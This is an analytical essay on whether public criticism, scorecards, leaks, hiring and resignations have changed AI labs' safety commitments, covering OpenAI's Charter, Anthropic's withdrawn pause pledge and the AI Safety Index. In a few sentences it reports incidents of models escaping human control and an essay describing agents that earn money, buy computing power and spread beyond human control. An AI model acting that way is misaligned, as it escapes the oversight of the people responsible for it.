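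In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. On 8 March 2026, a widely shared blog post argued that this condition had been met. On 26 April, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles to guide OpenAI's work, and the promise was not among them.

*Their principles*, an essay on Substack, called it the most distinctive thing in the Charter and concluded, "It is gone." The essay also noted that the Charter mentions AGI 12 times and the new principles only twice.

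But OpenAI had not deleted the Charter, which was still on its website with the promise intact on 24 June, almost two months after the new principles appeared. The restructuring terms of October 2025 had also preserved it, so deleting it could have caused trouble with two attorneys general. The promise was therefore still in force, at least formally, when critics said OpenAI had abandoned it.

The promise may matter less in practice than it did. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guide its work and listed them without the promise. Altman had also pledged to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". He made a poor start on that pledge, because his post didn't mention the Charter or explain how the two documents fit together.

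The closest passage in the new principles says that OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the Charter in one way, because it doesn't depend on a rival being ahead. However, Altman described this collaboration as an expectation, not a commitment, and didn't specify what would trigger it.

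OpenAI could have disputed that the condition was met in March. The Charter's typical trigger is a rival with a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but the rival must also get close to AGI before OpenAI does. If OpenAI and Anthropic were equally close, the Charter doesn't specify which should give way. It defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which leaves plenty of room for argument. OpenAI would also have to agree that the rival was safety-conscious.

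Calls for a company to honour a promise could plausibly lead it to drop the promise sooner. A promise whose condition hasn't been met requires nothing of the company and makes it look principled. Once people argue that the condition has been met, the company has to comply, explain why it won't, or drop the promise. OpenAI would have had to abandon its business to comply, so if the post had any effect, it was far more likely to lead OpenAI to drop the promise than to honour it.

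The sequence of events can't show that this happened. At the illustrative rate of four policy changes a year at one lab, the chance of at least one in any 49 days is

1 − exp(−4 × 49/365) ≈ 42%.

There were other reasons to publish principles that spring. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* described them as a likely response to criticism of OpenAI's Pentagon contract. That criticism had peaked a week before the blog post. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) suggested growing political pressure and the prospect of regulation as reasons, and noted that a boycott campaign called QuitGPT was raising some of the same questions about who benefits from AI. If either article is right, Altman was responding to critics other than those who wanted him to honour the Charter.

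The form of the change also counts against the theory. If the post had alarmed OpenAI, the natural response would have been to edit the promise and leave the rest of the Charter alone. Altman instead wrote a new document about prosperity and decentralised power, and left out nearly everything in the old one, including the statement that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Early drafts could help settle this. If a draft from February already lacked the promise, the post didn't cause its omission. The theory would look much stronger if the promise was in a draft from early March but missing from one from late March.

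### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which said that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". It had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signatories included the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Max Tegmark, whose institute organised the pause letter of 2023, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

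Critics accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Center for AI Safety, in its announcement, cited the February policy change and accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. The Center also objected that the company was presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage.

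The signatories wrote that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" is not a fair description of the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced in a long blog post and discussed with *Time* in advance. The word fits later edits better, such as July's, which reduced the number of employees entitled to read unredacted risk reports, though Anthropic disclosed that edit too, in its changelog.

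The share sale went ahead the next day. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters, including Jacob Coxon, gathered outside the company's headquarters to demand a ban on AI that improves itself. The shares still closed 17% above the offer price. This gain can't be compared with King and Soule's results for protests, because their method needs months of earlier share prices and Anthropic had none. But it fits their finding that investors react to news they didn't expect, since Anthropic's prospectus had already warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

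A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remained true to its vision and was trying to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. Anthropic did not restore the promise to pause.

Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development.

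The policy change came 12 days after the statement. At four changes a year, the chance of one falling within 12 days is about 12%, so the timing is weak evidence that the statement influenced the change. But it doesn't match the signatories' concern well. They were worried about what Anthropic was building, and a company can stop releasing models to the public and still train them and use them for its own research. They also made no specific request of Anthropic, and instead asked the public to "reject its reckless attempt to amass power", which no policy change could satisfy.

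Anthropic also had its own reasons to wait until late November. Announcing a pause before the share sale would have worried investors. OpenAI had already shown that a lab could delay its models and recover, and both companies had agreed under the White House accord to set up internal safety teams by the end of the year. The statement may have made Amodei more eager to show caution, but Coxon's resignation and two months of public alarm could have had the same effect.

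Amodei knew what his critics thought and disagreed with them, at least about the promise to pause, so ignorance of the criticism does not explain what Anthropic refused to change. In October he replied to the critic Nathan Calvin during the argument over the company's leaked bill, an exchange that *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses at length.

Critics were right that Anthropic weakened the text in its February rewrite, which dropped its general promise to pause. But nine months later, Anthropic held back models even though no general promise required it to, so the text was a poor guide to what the company would do.

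### Retreats that criticism may have prevented

People who believe in public criticism can reasonably reply that without it, Anthropic might have abolished its policy, OpenAI might have deleted the Charter, and Google might have dropped its ban years earlier. Labs know that critics will read every revision, so some of the influence may come before any criticism is published.

This is plausible, but it could be said of any case in which a lab weakens a commitment without dropping it entirely. It is useful only if it predicts something we would not otherwise expect.

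In the cases here, the most famous promises survived less well than obscure ones, which is evidence against the idea that fear of criticism protects promises. Anthropic dropped the best-known sentence in its policy and kept little-known ones, such as its promise not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns. Google removed its list of forbidden uses, the only part of its principles that most people had heard of. But famous promises may also be the hardest to keep, so a fair comparison would need promises about equally hard to keep.

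Labs that fear criticism would probably also announce weakened commitments when few people are watching. Google published its new principles on the day its parent company reported its annual results, which could have been an attempt to avoid attention. Anthropic, by contrast, gave *Time* an exclusive about its change. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, but a researcher could collect the dates of every weakened commitment since 2023 and check whether they cluster before holidays and during other big news.

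Counting retreats wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose that a lab would weaken a major promise in 40% of years without public criticism and in 30% of years with it. That would be an important effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a researcher would need about

7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

lab-years with criticism and as many without, or about 70 years of each from five labs.

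Drafts are a much more promising source of evidence. Anthropic's board and its Trust have to consider each revision before the company publishes it, so there must be earlier versions and comments on them. If a draft of the February rewrite had no promises to delay at all, and somebody restored two of them because of how the public would react, that would be nearly conclusive evidence that anticipated criticism mattered. If the drafts never mention critics, it probably mattered little, although executives may not write such worries down. Lawsuits sometimes make such documents public, as Musk's case did for OpenAI. Former employees who helped with the drafting could also describe what their colleagues wanted to remove and why they kept it.

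## Scorecards and counts of kept promises

Google's ban on AI weapons and Anthropic's promise to pause are well known partly because the companies dropped them. Promises that a lab kept, or never acted on, attract less attention. A scorecard helps correct for this because the people who compile it have to check every company against the same list.

### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 or later. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They looked for evidence that each company had met each item by the end of 2024, accepting only what the companies had published. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and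 item and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of the 30 items), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Meta scored 67%. Apple, which joined a year after the first signatories, scored lowest with 13%. xAI was not a signatory.

Companies did worst on protecting their models' trained parameters, or weights, from theft. Wang and colleagues report that 11 companies scored zero. They give the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because Palantir gets no points for this commitment in their text but full marks in their tables. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for giving the government non-public information about risks, and no company got credit for helping citizens understand the technology.

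The highest average, 92%, was for watermarking. But half of the companies passed because they made no audio or image models. Without the four watermarking items, the overall average would be about 47%.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so these figures don't show that companies broke half their promises. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a lab may guard its weights well and have good reasons not to describe how. Some scores are probably too generous, because the commitments were vague and the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did something that undermined them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues noted that the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

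A high score is also weak evidence that the pledge changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, while the eight companies that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the early signatories' business practices better. If so, some companies were promising to do what they already did. Scoring the same 30 items as they stood in June 2023, using archived web pages, could show how much changed after the companies signed, but it wouldn't separate the effect of the pledge from that of new laws or customers' demands.

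### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, has graded AI companies since December 2024. For the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. They gave letter grades in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 2.0 for a C, and averaged them.

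The table compares the five frontier labs' scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (December 2025).

| Lab | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
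| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| Average of the five | 1.76 | 1.87 | 1.78 |

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C on a change of 0.03 points, and the five labs' average was almost the same in July 2026 as a year earlier. Over that year the number of indicators rose from 33 to 37 and some reviewers changed, so small movements mean very little. xAI's fall is large enough to take seriously. Among the other companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

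Axios led its coverage with the retreat from earlier promises. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause. The retreat by all four labs suggests a shared cause rather than something particular to Anthropic. Competition is the obvious candidate, since some of the revised commitments make a lab's duties depend on what its rivals do.

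Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026, even though it withdrew its promise to pause, the one its critics care about most, between those two editions. The reviewers liked the framework's detailed definitions, risk tiers and provisions for outside review. One reviewer, however, wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board".

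Mistral told Axios that the institute's method penalises open models, because the businesses that download them decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. This is a reasonable complaint about indicators such as whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, since Meta has also released open models and has published one.

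The institute isn't a neutral examiner either. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. These two indicators can't change the overall grades much, but they mean that the grades reward companies for cooperating with the institute as well as for being careful.

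### Advice that labs followed and advice they ignored

Each edition includes advice for individual companies, which makes it possible to check what they did next.

| Advice | Given in | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: publish a full whistleblowing policy | July 2025 | Published |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: publish a full whistleblowing policy | July 2025 | None had |
| xAI: improve its draft safety framework | July 2025 | Final version out by November 2025 |
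| Z.ai: publish the framework it promised at Seoul | July 2025 | Not published |
| Every company: publish a concrete plan for controlling the superhuman AI it hopes to build | July 2025 | No plan that the reviewers found credible |
| Meta: answer the institute's survey | December 2025 | Answered |
| Meta: sign the EU's code of practice | December 2025 | Had declined |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind: make thresholds measurable | December 2025 | Still mostly qualitative |
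| OpenAI and Google DeepMind: lobby less against state safety laws | December 2025 | Reviewers still found both fairly hostile to regulation |

Labs ignored much of the institute's company-specific advice. The institute had described this advice as needing only "relatively modest effort", so it should have been easier to follow than most of what critics ask for.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute called OpenAI the only company it had graded that had published its full whistleblowing policy. It added that OpenAI did so only after the press revealed its restrictive non-disparagement terms. The file name of the copy the Institute links to is dated October 2024, two months before the first edition of its Index. If that date is right, Kelsey Piper's reporting in May 2024 explains the publication much better than the Index does.

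Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is a better candidate for a change prompted by public recommendations. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to match OpenAI by publishing its policy. By December, the institute noted that Anthropic had promised to do so soon, and the policy was public by June 2026. California's SB 53 took effect between December and June, but the provisions the institute lists require an anonymous reporting channel, not a published policy.

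Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI received the same advice at the same time and faced the same law, but none of them published a full policy. The advice and the law were therefore not enough on their own. Anthropic may also have been motivated by a wish to be seen as the most careful lab, and the example of OpenAI, its closest rival, may have mattered as much as the grade.

Meta followed the easiest advice it received in December 2025, which was to answer the institute's survey. It had still not signed the EU's code of practice or submitted a report under the G7's voluntary scheme, both of which the institute had encouraged. Answering a survey takes some staff time, while signing the code would make it harder for Meta to argue later that the code's demands were unreasonable. The reviewers also noticed that Meta's attitude to risk had changed after a leadership reshuffle, so the grade may not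 have been why it answered.

The clearest effect of the Index on company behaviour is that some companies answer its survey. Three of seven companies responded in July 2025, five of eight in December, and five of nine in July 2026. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) presented the December figure as a win for transparency, although only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new since July. xAI then stopped responding. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He is not a neutral judge, but a safety team could plausibly use an awkward question from outside to get a decision from its own executives.

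### Better scores without better conduct

The institute also scores whistleblowing policies out of ten on each of 29 criteria. Between July 2025 and July 2026, Google's average rose from 1.5 to 5.6, although Google had published no policy. Google had answered the institute's survey, and the institute gives a zero when it has no information. The higher score may therefore mean that Google improved its protections for staff, or only that it described protections they already had.

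Some of the scores also look inconsistent. Over the same year, Anthropic's mark for having outsiders certify its reporting system fell from 8 to 0, and its mark for measuring how well the system works fell from 7 to 0. Anthropic is unlikely to have abandoned both practices while it was publishing a fuller policy. A stricter reading of the same evidence would better explain the drops.

Google received full marks for protecting staff who go to the media after internal and official channels have failed, while OpenAI got five out of ten and Anthropic and Meta got zero. This protection is close to the most ambitious demand in the 2024 Right to Warn letter. However, Google's score is based mainly on what the company told the institute, so an employee considering going to the media would still want the promise in writing.

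Meta's average policy score nearly doubled, from 2.4 to 4.7. At the same time, Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. An arbitrator barred her from promoting the book, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The reviewers considered this in Meta's overall governance grade, but anyone using the policy scores to measure the effect of criticism would conclude that Meta had become much more tolerant of it.

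Praise doesn't always preserve a good practice either. In July 2025 the reviewers praised Anthropic as the only company to have run a trial with human participants to test whether its model increased the risk of bioterrorism. In July 2026 they found that no company had run such a trial on the flagship models they were grading.

### The Seoul pledges

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute reports on seven of them. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, but Z.ai and Mistral had not.

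xAI missed the deadline and then complied. It still had only a draft when the institute graded it in July 2025, and the December edition listed the finished framework as progress. The institute's advice could have hastened it, but European rules for general-purpose AI models took effect that August, and xAI signed the safety chapter of the code that helps companies follow them. The framework also did little for xAI's grade in this area, which stayed at D+ in December and then fell to D.

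The December edition also listed Meta's framework as progress. But OpenAI had credited it in its own document the previous April, so Meta must have published the framework before the July edition. Readers can't assume, then, that everything under "progress" happened after the institute's last round of criticism.

Z.ai is the clearest case of a company that ignored repeated advice. The institute asked for Z.ai's framework in all three editions from July 2025 onwards. Z.ai may see less need for a voluntary framework because it already answers to Chinese regulators. Hostility to the institute doesn't explain the delay, since Z.ai's chief executive had signed the institute's statement on superintelligence and the company answered every survey during that period, though it skipped the whistleblowing questions in 2026.

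Companies also pledged to hold back models that exceeded their risk thresholds, which is harder than publishing a framework. The institute doesn't report whether they did so. It records Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented", based on Anthropic's own survey answer. A company could weaken its thresholds, follow the weaker version and get the same result.

### A fairer test of grading

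A researcher could test whether grades change what labs do by using the method McDonnell and King applied to boycotts, with ungraded practices as the comparison group.

Suppose labs follow 30% of the graded practices before an edition of the scorecard comes out and 42% a year later, while the share of ungraded practices they follow rises from 30% to 38%. The estimated effect of grading is 12 − 8 = 4 percentage points. Without the ungraded practices for comparison, the estimate would be 12 points.

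To track changes in a lab's behavior, a scorecard would have to keep its list of practices and its standard for passing fixed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) has scored developers on 100 indicators since 2023, but its compilers updated the indicators in 2025 and made several stricter. The update keeps the scores useful to readers, but a lab could now lose points without becoming more secretive.

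Suitable ungraded practices are also hard to find. For example, the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because companies seldom disclose this, so a researcher couldn't easily track it either. If labs neglected ungraded practices to improve their grades, the comparison would also make grading look more beneficial than it was.

Random selection would solve part of this problem. The institute could list 60 practices that outsiders can observe, score them all privately, and publish its scores and advice for 30 chosen at random. A year later it would score all 60 again. Critics could still write about anything in the meantime, and the institute could exempt anything urgent from the experiment.

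If labs adopted 10% of the practices they lacked each year without grading and 20% with it, the researchers would need about

7.84 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

missing practices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Five labs that each lacked 20 practices in each group would supply 100 a year, so the test would take about two years. It would take longer in practice, because a lab that rewrites one policy may adopt a dozen practices at once, and those shouldn't count as a dozen independent decisions. Even so, it would be much quicker than a similar experiment on public statements.

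The test would miss any influence that changed graded and ungraded practices alike. For example, it would show no effect if campaigners used the AI Safety Index to win a law that changed both. This kind of influence could be important. Research by Kogen (2024), which Wang and colleagues cite, found that an earlier scorecard for technology and telecommunications companies gave social movements clear and newsworthy information.

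## What people inside the labs say, and influence through ideas and hiring

A lab's leaders know why they changed a policy, and so do some of the people who worked for them. But executives' public accounts can be self-serving, and people who resign over safety want to be proved right.

Private documents are better evidence because nobody wrote them to impress the public, but their writers had other audiences to please. An email to a rich donor is partly a sales pitch, and a chief executive who writes to thousands of employees has to expect a leak.

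### Court exhibits and leaked messages

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many such documents public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes emails, diary entries and embarrassing text messages that came out at the trial, and *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field) summarises each exhibit. The exhibits released on the first two days date from 2015 to early 2018, years before OpenAI had a safety framework for commentators to criticise. Most of them concern money, control of the company and fear of Google's DeepMind.

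One exhibit records an objection from someone who wasn't a founder. In September 2017, the founders were discussing a for-profit company. Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, told him that according to Altman, Holden Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might give more money if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Karnofsky ran a foundation that had pledged OpenAI $30 million, and he sat on OpenAI's board, so this was private pressure from a donor, not public commentary. Musk also threatened that month to stop funding OpenAI unless his co-founders committed to the nonprofit. OpenAI didn't create its for-profit subsidiary until 2019.

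There is clearer evidence that a blog post reached OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI launched in December 2015 with a promise to share its research. Six days later Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a large following among people worried about AI, published "Should AI Be Open?", which argued that such openness could be dangerous. Someone whose name is redacted sent Musk the post and asked for his counter-arguments. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman about the post. He summarised its worry that publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI. In the part of the email that OpenAI later published, he concluded that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". Fortune (2024) reported that Musk replied "Yup".

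This is close to conclusive evidence that the founders took the essay seriously. It is weaker evidence that the essay changed their plans, because Sutskever may have expected to become less open anyway. He also thought OpenAI should keep sharing everything for the time being, because it helped with recruitment. By 2023, when OpenAI withheld details of how it trained GPT-4, it cited competition as well as safety. The essay may have given OpenAI a safety argument for secrecy that later served its commercial interests.

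In early March 2026, during the dispute over Pentagon contracts, The Information published a leaked memo in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that OpenAI's public explanations were misleading. He wrote that it didn't matter that they had convinced some people on Twitter, and that his main worry was that they would convince OpenAI's employees. He later apologised for the memo's tone. A chief executive who thinks this way will probably worry more about a critic whom researchers respect than about one with a larger audience.

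In an earlier memo, which Wired published in July 2025, Amodei defended a decision to seek investment from Gulf states. He expected outsiders to accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy but went ahead anyway, telling staff that such people understood the issues poorly. He argued that a company could want a rule for everyone and, without contradiction, still do what its competitors did if the rule failed. Seven months later, Anthropic used similar reasoning to justify withdrawing its promise to pause.

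On 11 September 2026, three days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told employees OpenAI was open to slowing development alongside other leading labs. Slashdot's summary of the report, *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), mentions growing concern about capable systems and incidents in which models had escaped human control, but it doesn't mention Coxon.

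These documents rarely mention critics, but that is only weak evidence that critics didn't matter. Lawyers chose the exhibits to argue about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, and employees tend to leak messages that alarm or embarrass someone. If someone had written a short note agreeing with a critic and saying the policy should change, it probably wouldn't have become public through either the lawsuit or a leak.

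### Warnings that helped to start the race

On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky has spent much of his career arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, so speeding it up was the opposite of what he wanted. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding, and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

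Altman may have been teasing an opponent, and the remark also suited him because it made OpenAI look as if it grew out of concern about safety. But older documents partly support the remark. In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as the best thing he had seen on the subject. In a second post, he thanked several people for reading drafts, including Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Yudkowsky's research institute at the time.

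That May, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. Altman accepted that AI was dangerous but drew a conclusion that Yudkowsky would have rejected.

Musk had also read Bostrom. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, says that Bostrom's book packaged arguments Yudkowsky and others had made for years, and that it briefly alarmed Musk, who then set out to build AGI himself. Goertzel, an AGI researcher, considers Yudkowsky's thesis "extremely incorrect", so he has no reason to flatter Yudkowsky. In November 2015, Musk wrote to Altman that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action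 should follow belief".

*Superintelligence* can't be the whole explanation. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, months before the book came out, and Musk repeatedly brought up DeepMind in his emails. He and Altman might have started a rival lab even if they hadn't read Bostrom.

Concern about catastrophe better explains the safeguards they discussed. In October 2015 Altman proposed a Safety Board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. A month later he suggested bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Someone who only wanted to beat Google would have had little use for either. But Altman was asking Musk for $100 million, and Musk cared about safety, so the proposals may have been partly meant to win him over.

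Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks the same ideas still push labs forward. In comments quoted in Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, he argues that the AI safety community made "taking AGI seriously" a condition of being a good person. To people who think this way, including many at Anthropic, the whole future seems to depend on who controls self-improving AI, so building it first can look like a duty.

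Arguments may achieve little even with an expert reader, as Yoshua Bengio's experience shows. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he admits that for years he minimised colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He changed his mind when ChatGPT came out. The warnings probably helped him interpret what he was seeing, but they had not persuaded him on their own.

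### Where Anthropic's scaling policy came from

The idea behind Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy came largely from ARC Evals, the evaluation group now called METR. It included the promise to stop if a model's capabilities outran the safeguards. Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, and ARC Evals published its own explanation of responsible scaling policies a week later.

The proposal's ideas had reached Anthropic privately, although the public dates alone suggest that it came too late to influence the company. ARC Evals was already testing models for labs, and its staff knew the people they were trying to persuade. Paul Christiano, who founded its parent organisation, had worked with Amodei at OpenAI. Anthropic named Christiano as one of the first members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust in the same month it published the policy.

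Some of the thinking also took place inside the labs. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports a 2022 plan described by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Under the plan, people at OpenAI and elsewhere in the industry would evaluate long-term risks and get companies to commit voluntarily to what they would do when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Those commitments would then be a template for legislation. ARC Evals may therefore have turned a shared idea into something a company could adopt.

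Anthropic would probably have published a safety policy that autumn anyway, because the British government was asking labs for theirs before its AI summit in November. Without ARC Evals, that policy might have been a list of good practices with no promise to stop training. So the proposal very probably affected the content of the commitment, which is more than the pause letter achieved. The proposal was also much easier to accept, because the letter's signatories wanted labs to stop immediately, while Anthropic could adopt a scaling policy and continue training until its safeguards fell behind.

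### Hiring the critics

Labs can also hire critics. Dean Ball criticised Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and that same month he joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures to work on frontier AI policy. Transformer reported that he would keep his fellowship at a think tank and that his newsletter would remain "active and independent".

He continued to warn about AI in public. In a personal essay that September, he described agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread beyond human control. He also told Axios that OpenAI had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents and that he wanted it to have one. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that in October he urged a university audience to reject the industry's assumption that machines will inevitably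 replace humans as the driving force behind society. He said people in the industry shared this assumption because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good.

It is hard to tell whether Ball changed OpenAI. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, was giving similar warnings that September, and OpenAI may have hired Ball because its leaders already agreed with him. He was also an easy critic to hire because his criticism in June was of OpenAI's main competitor. Better evidence of his influence would be a commitment that OpenAI had refused to make before he arrived and then made because he argued for it. The policy on reporting incidents is a possible example, but OpenAI was already working on such a policy when Ball spoke to Axios, so he may have been describing someone else's decision.

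Anthropic employs people with similar histories. Karnofsky, who had objected to OpenAI's for-profit plans, now works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had written about AI risk for years before he joined the company. His essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) examines "capability restraint", his term for the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it. He published it less than a month after Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause. Employees who take restraint seriously were evidently not enough to save that promise, but they may have helped to keep the narrower promises to delay.

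Hiring also reduces independent criticism. Carlsmith says he is speaking only for himself, but readers can't know what he would have written if he worked elsewhere.

### What departures achieve

David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches, resigned in early October 2026 with an essay in *The Atlantic*. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that OpenAI's trial-and-error method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as its systems became more capable.

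Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. It had announced some of this work in August, so the reply is not evidence that Robinson changed anything.

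Five days after reports of Robinson's resignation, Bengio urged safety-minded researchers to leave the frontier companies. He granted that insiders have real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with making the next model easier to ship. He has an interest in the outcome because he is recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, which also makes his advice more practical, since researchers who leave would have somewhere else to work.

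Some evidence suggests that departures push labs to act. OpenAI formed its safety committee, which later requested delays to models, in May 2024, the month Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. But the outcry over exit agreements came in the same month, and OpenAI needed some new arrangement anyway after losing them both.

In September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling on the leading labs to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Goertzel reports that Altman and Musk quickly endorsed it and that Demis Hassabis did so more cautiously. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) describes these as new commitments from the labs' leaders. Coxon's resignation probably didn't give Amodei or Altman the idea, because Amodei had signed the employees' letter about pacing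 in July, and Altman had told his staff before the essay appeared that he was open to a joint slowdown. But it may well have affected when Amodei published.

Other departures had no visible effect. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* describes a week in February 2026 when Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Sharma's resignation didn't stop Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause about two weeks later, and nothing suggests that it caused the withdrawal.

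The case for staying at a lab is that its safeguards depend on the people who operate them. In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI had lost 14 of its roughly 30 AGI safety staff within months. He thought those who remained were losing influence, while the communications and lobbying teams had more say over what researchers could publish. In the week of Robinson's essay, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of Astra after it failed the company's safety tests. Someone inside had to run those tests and report the failure. Outside critics didn't have the results, so they could not have made that decision.

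A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a safety researcher who stays has a 2% chance each year of changing an important decision. Over five years, the chance of doing so at least once is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%.

Resigning in public would then be better only if it had more than a 10% chance of changing something equally important. A well-placed employee with new evidence might have that chance. The twentieth person to resign with the same complaint probably wouldn't, because journalists would have less to report. The lab would still lose someone who might have objected to a bad decision. Bengio would presumably say that 2% is too optimistic, and if the true figure is close to zero, an employee gives up very little by leaving.

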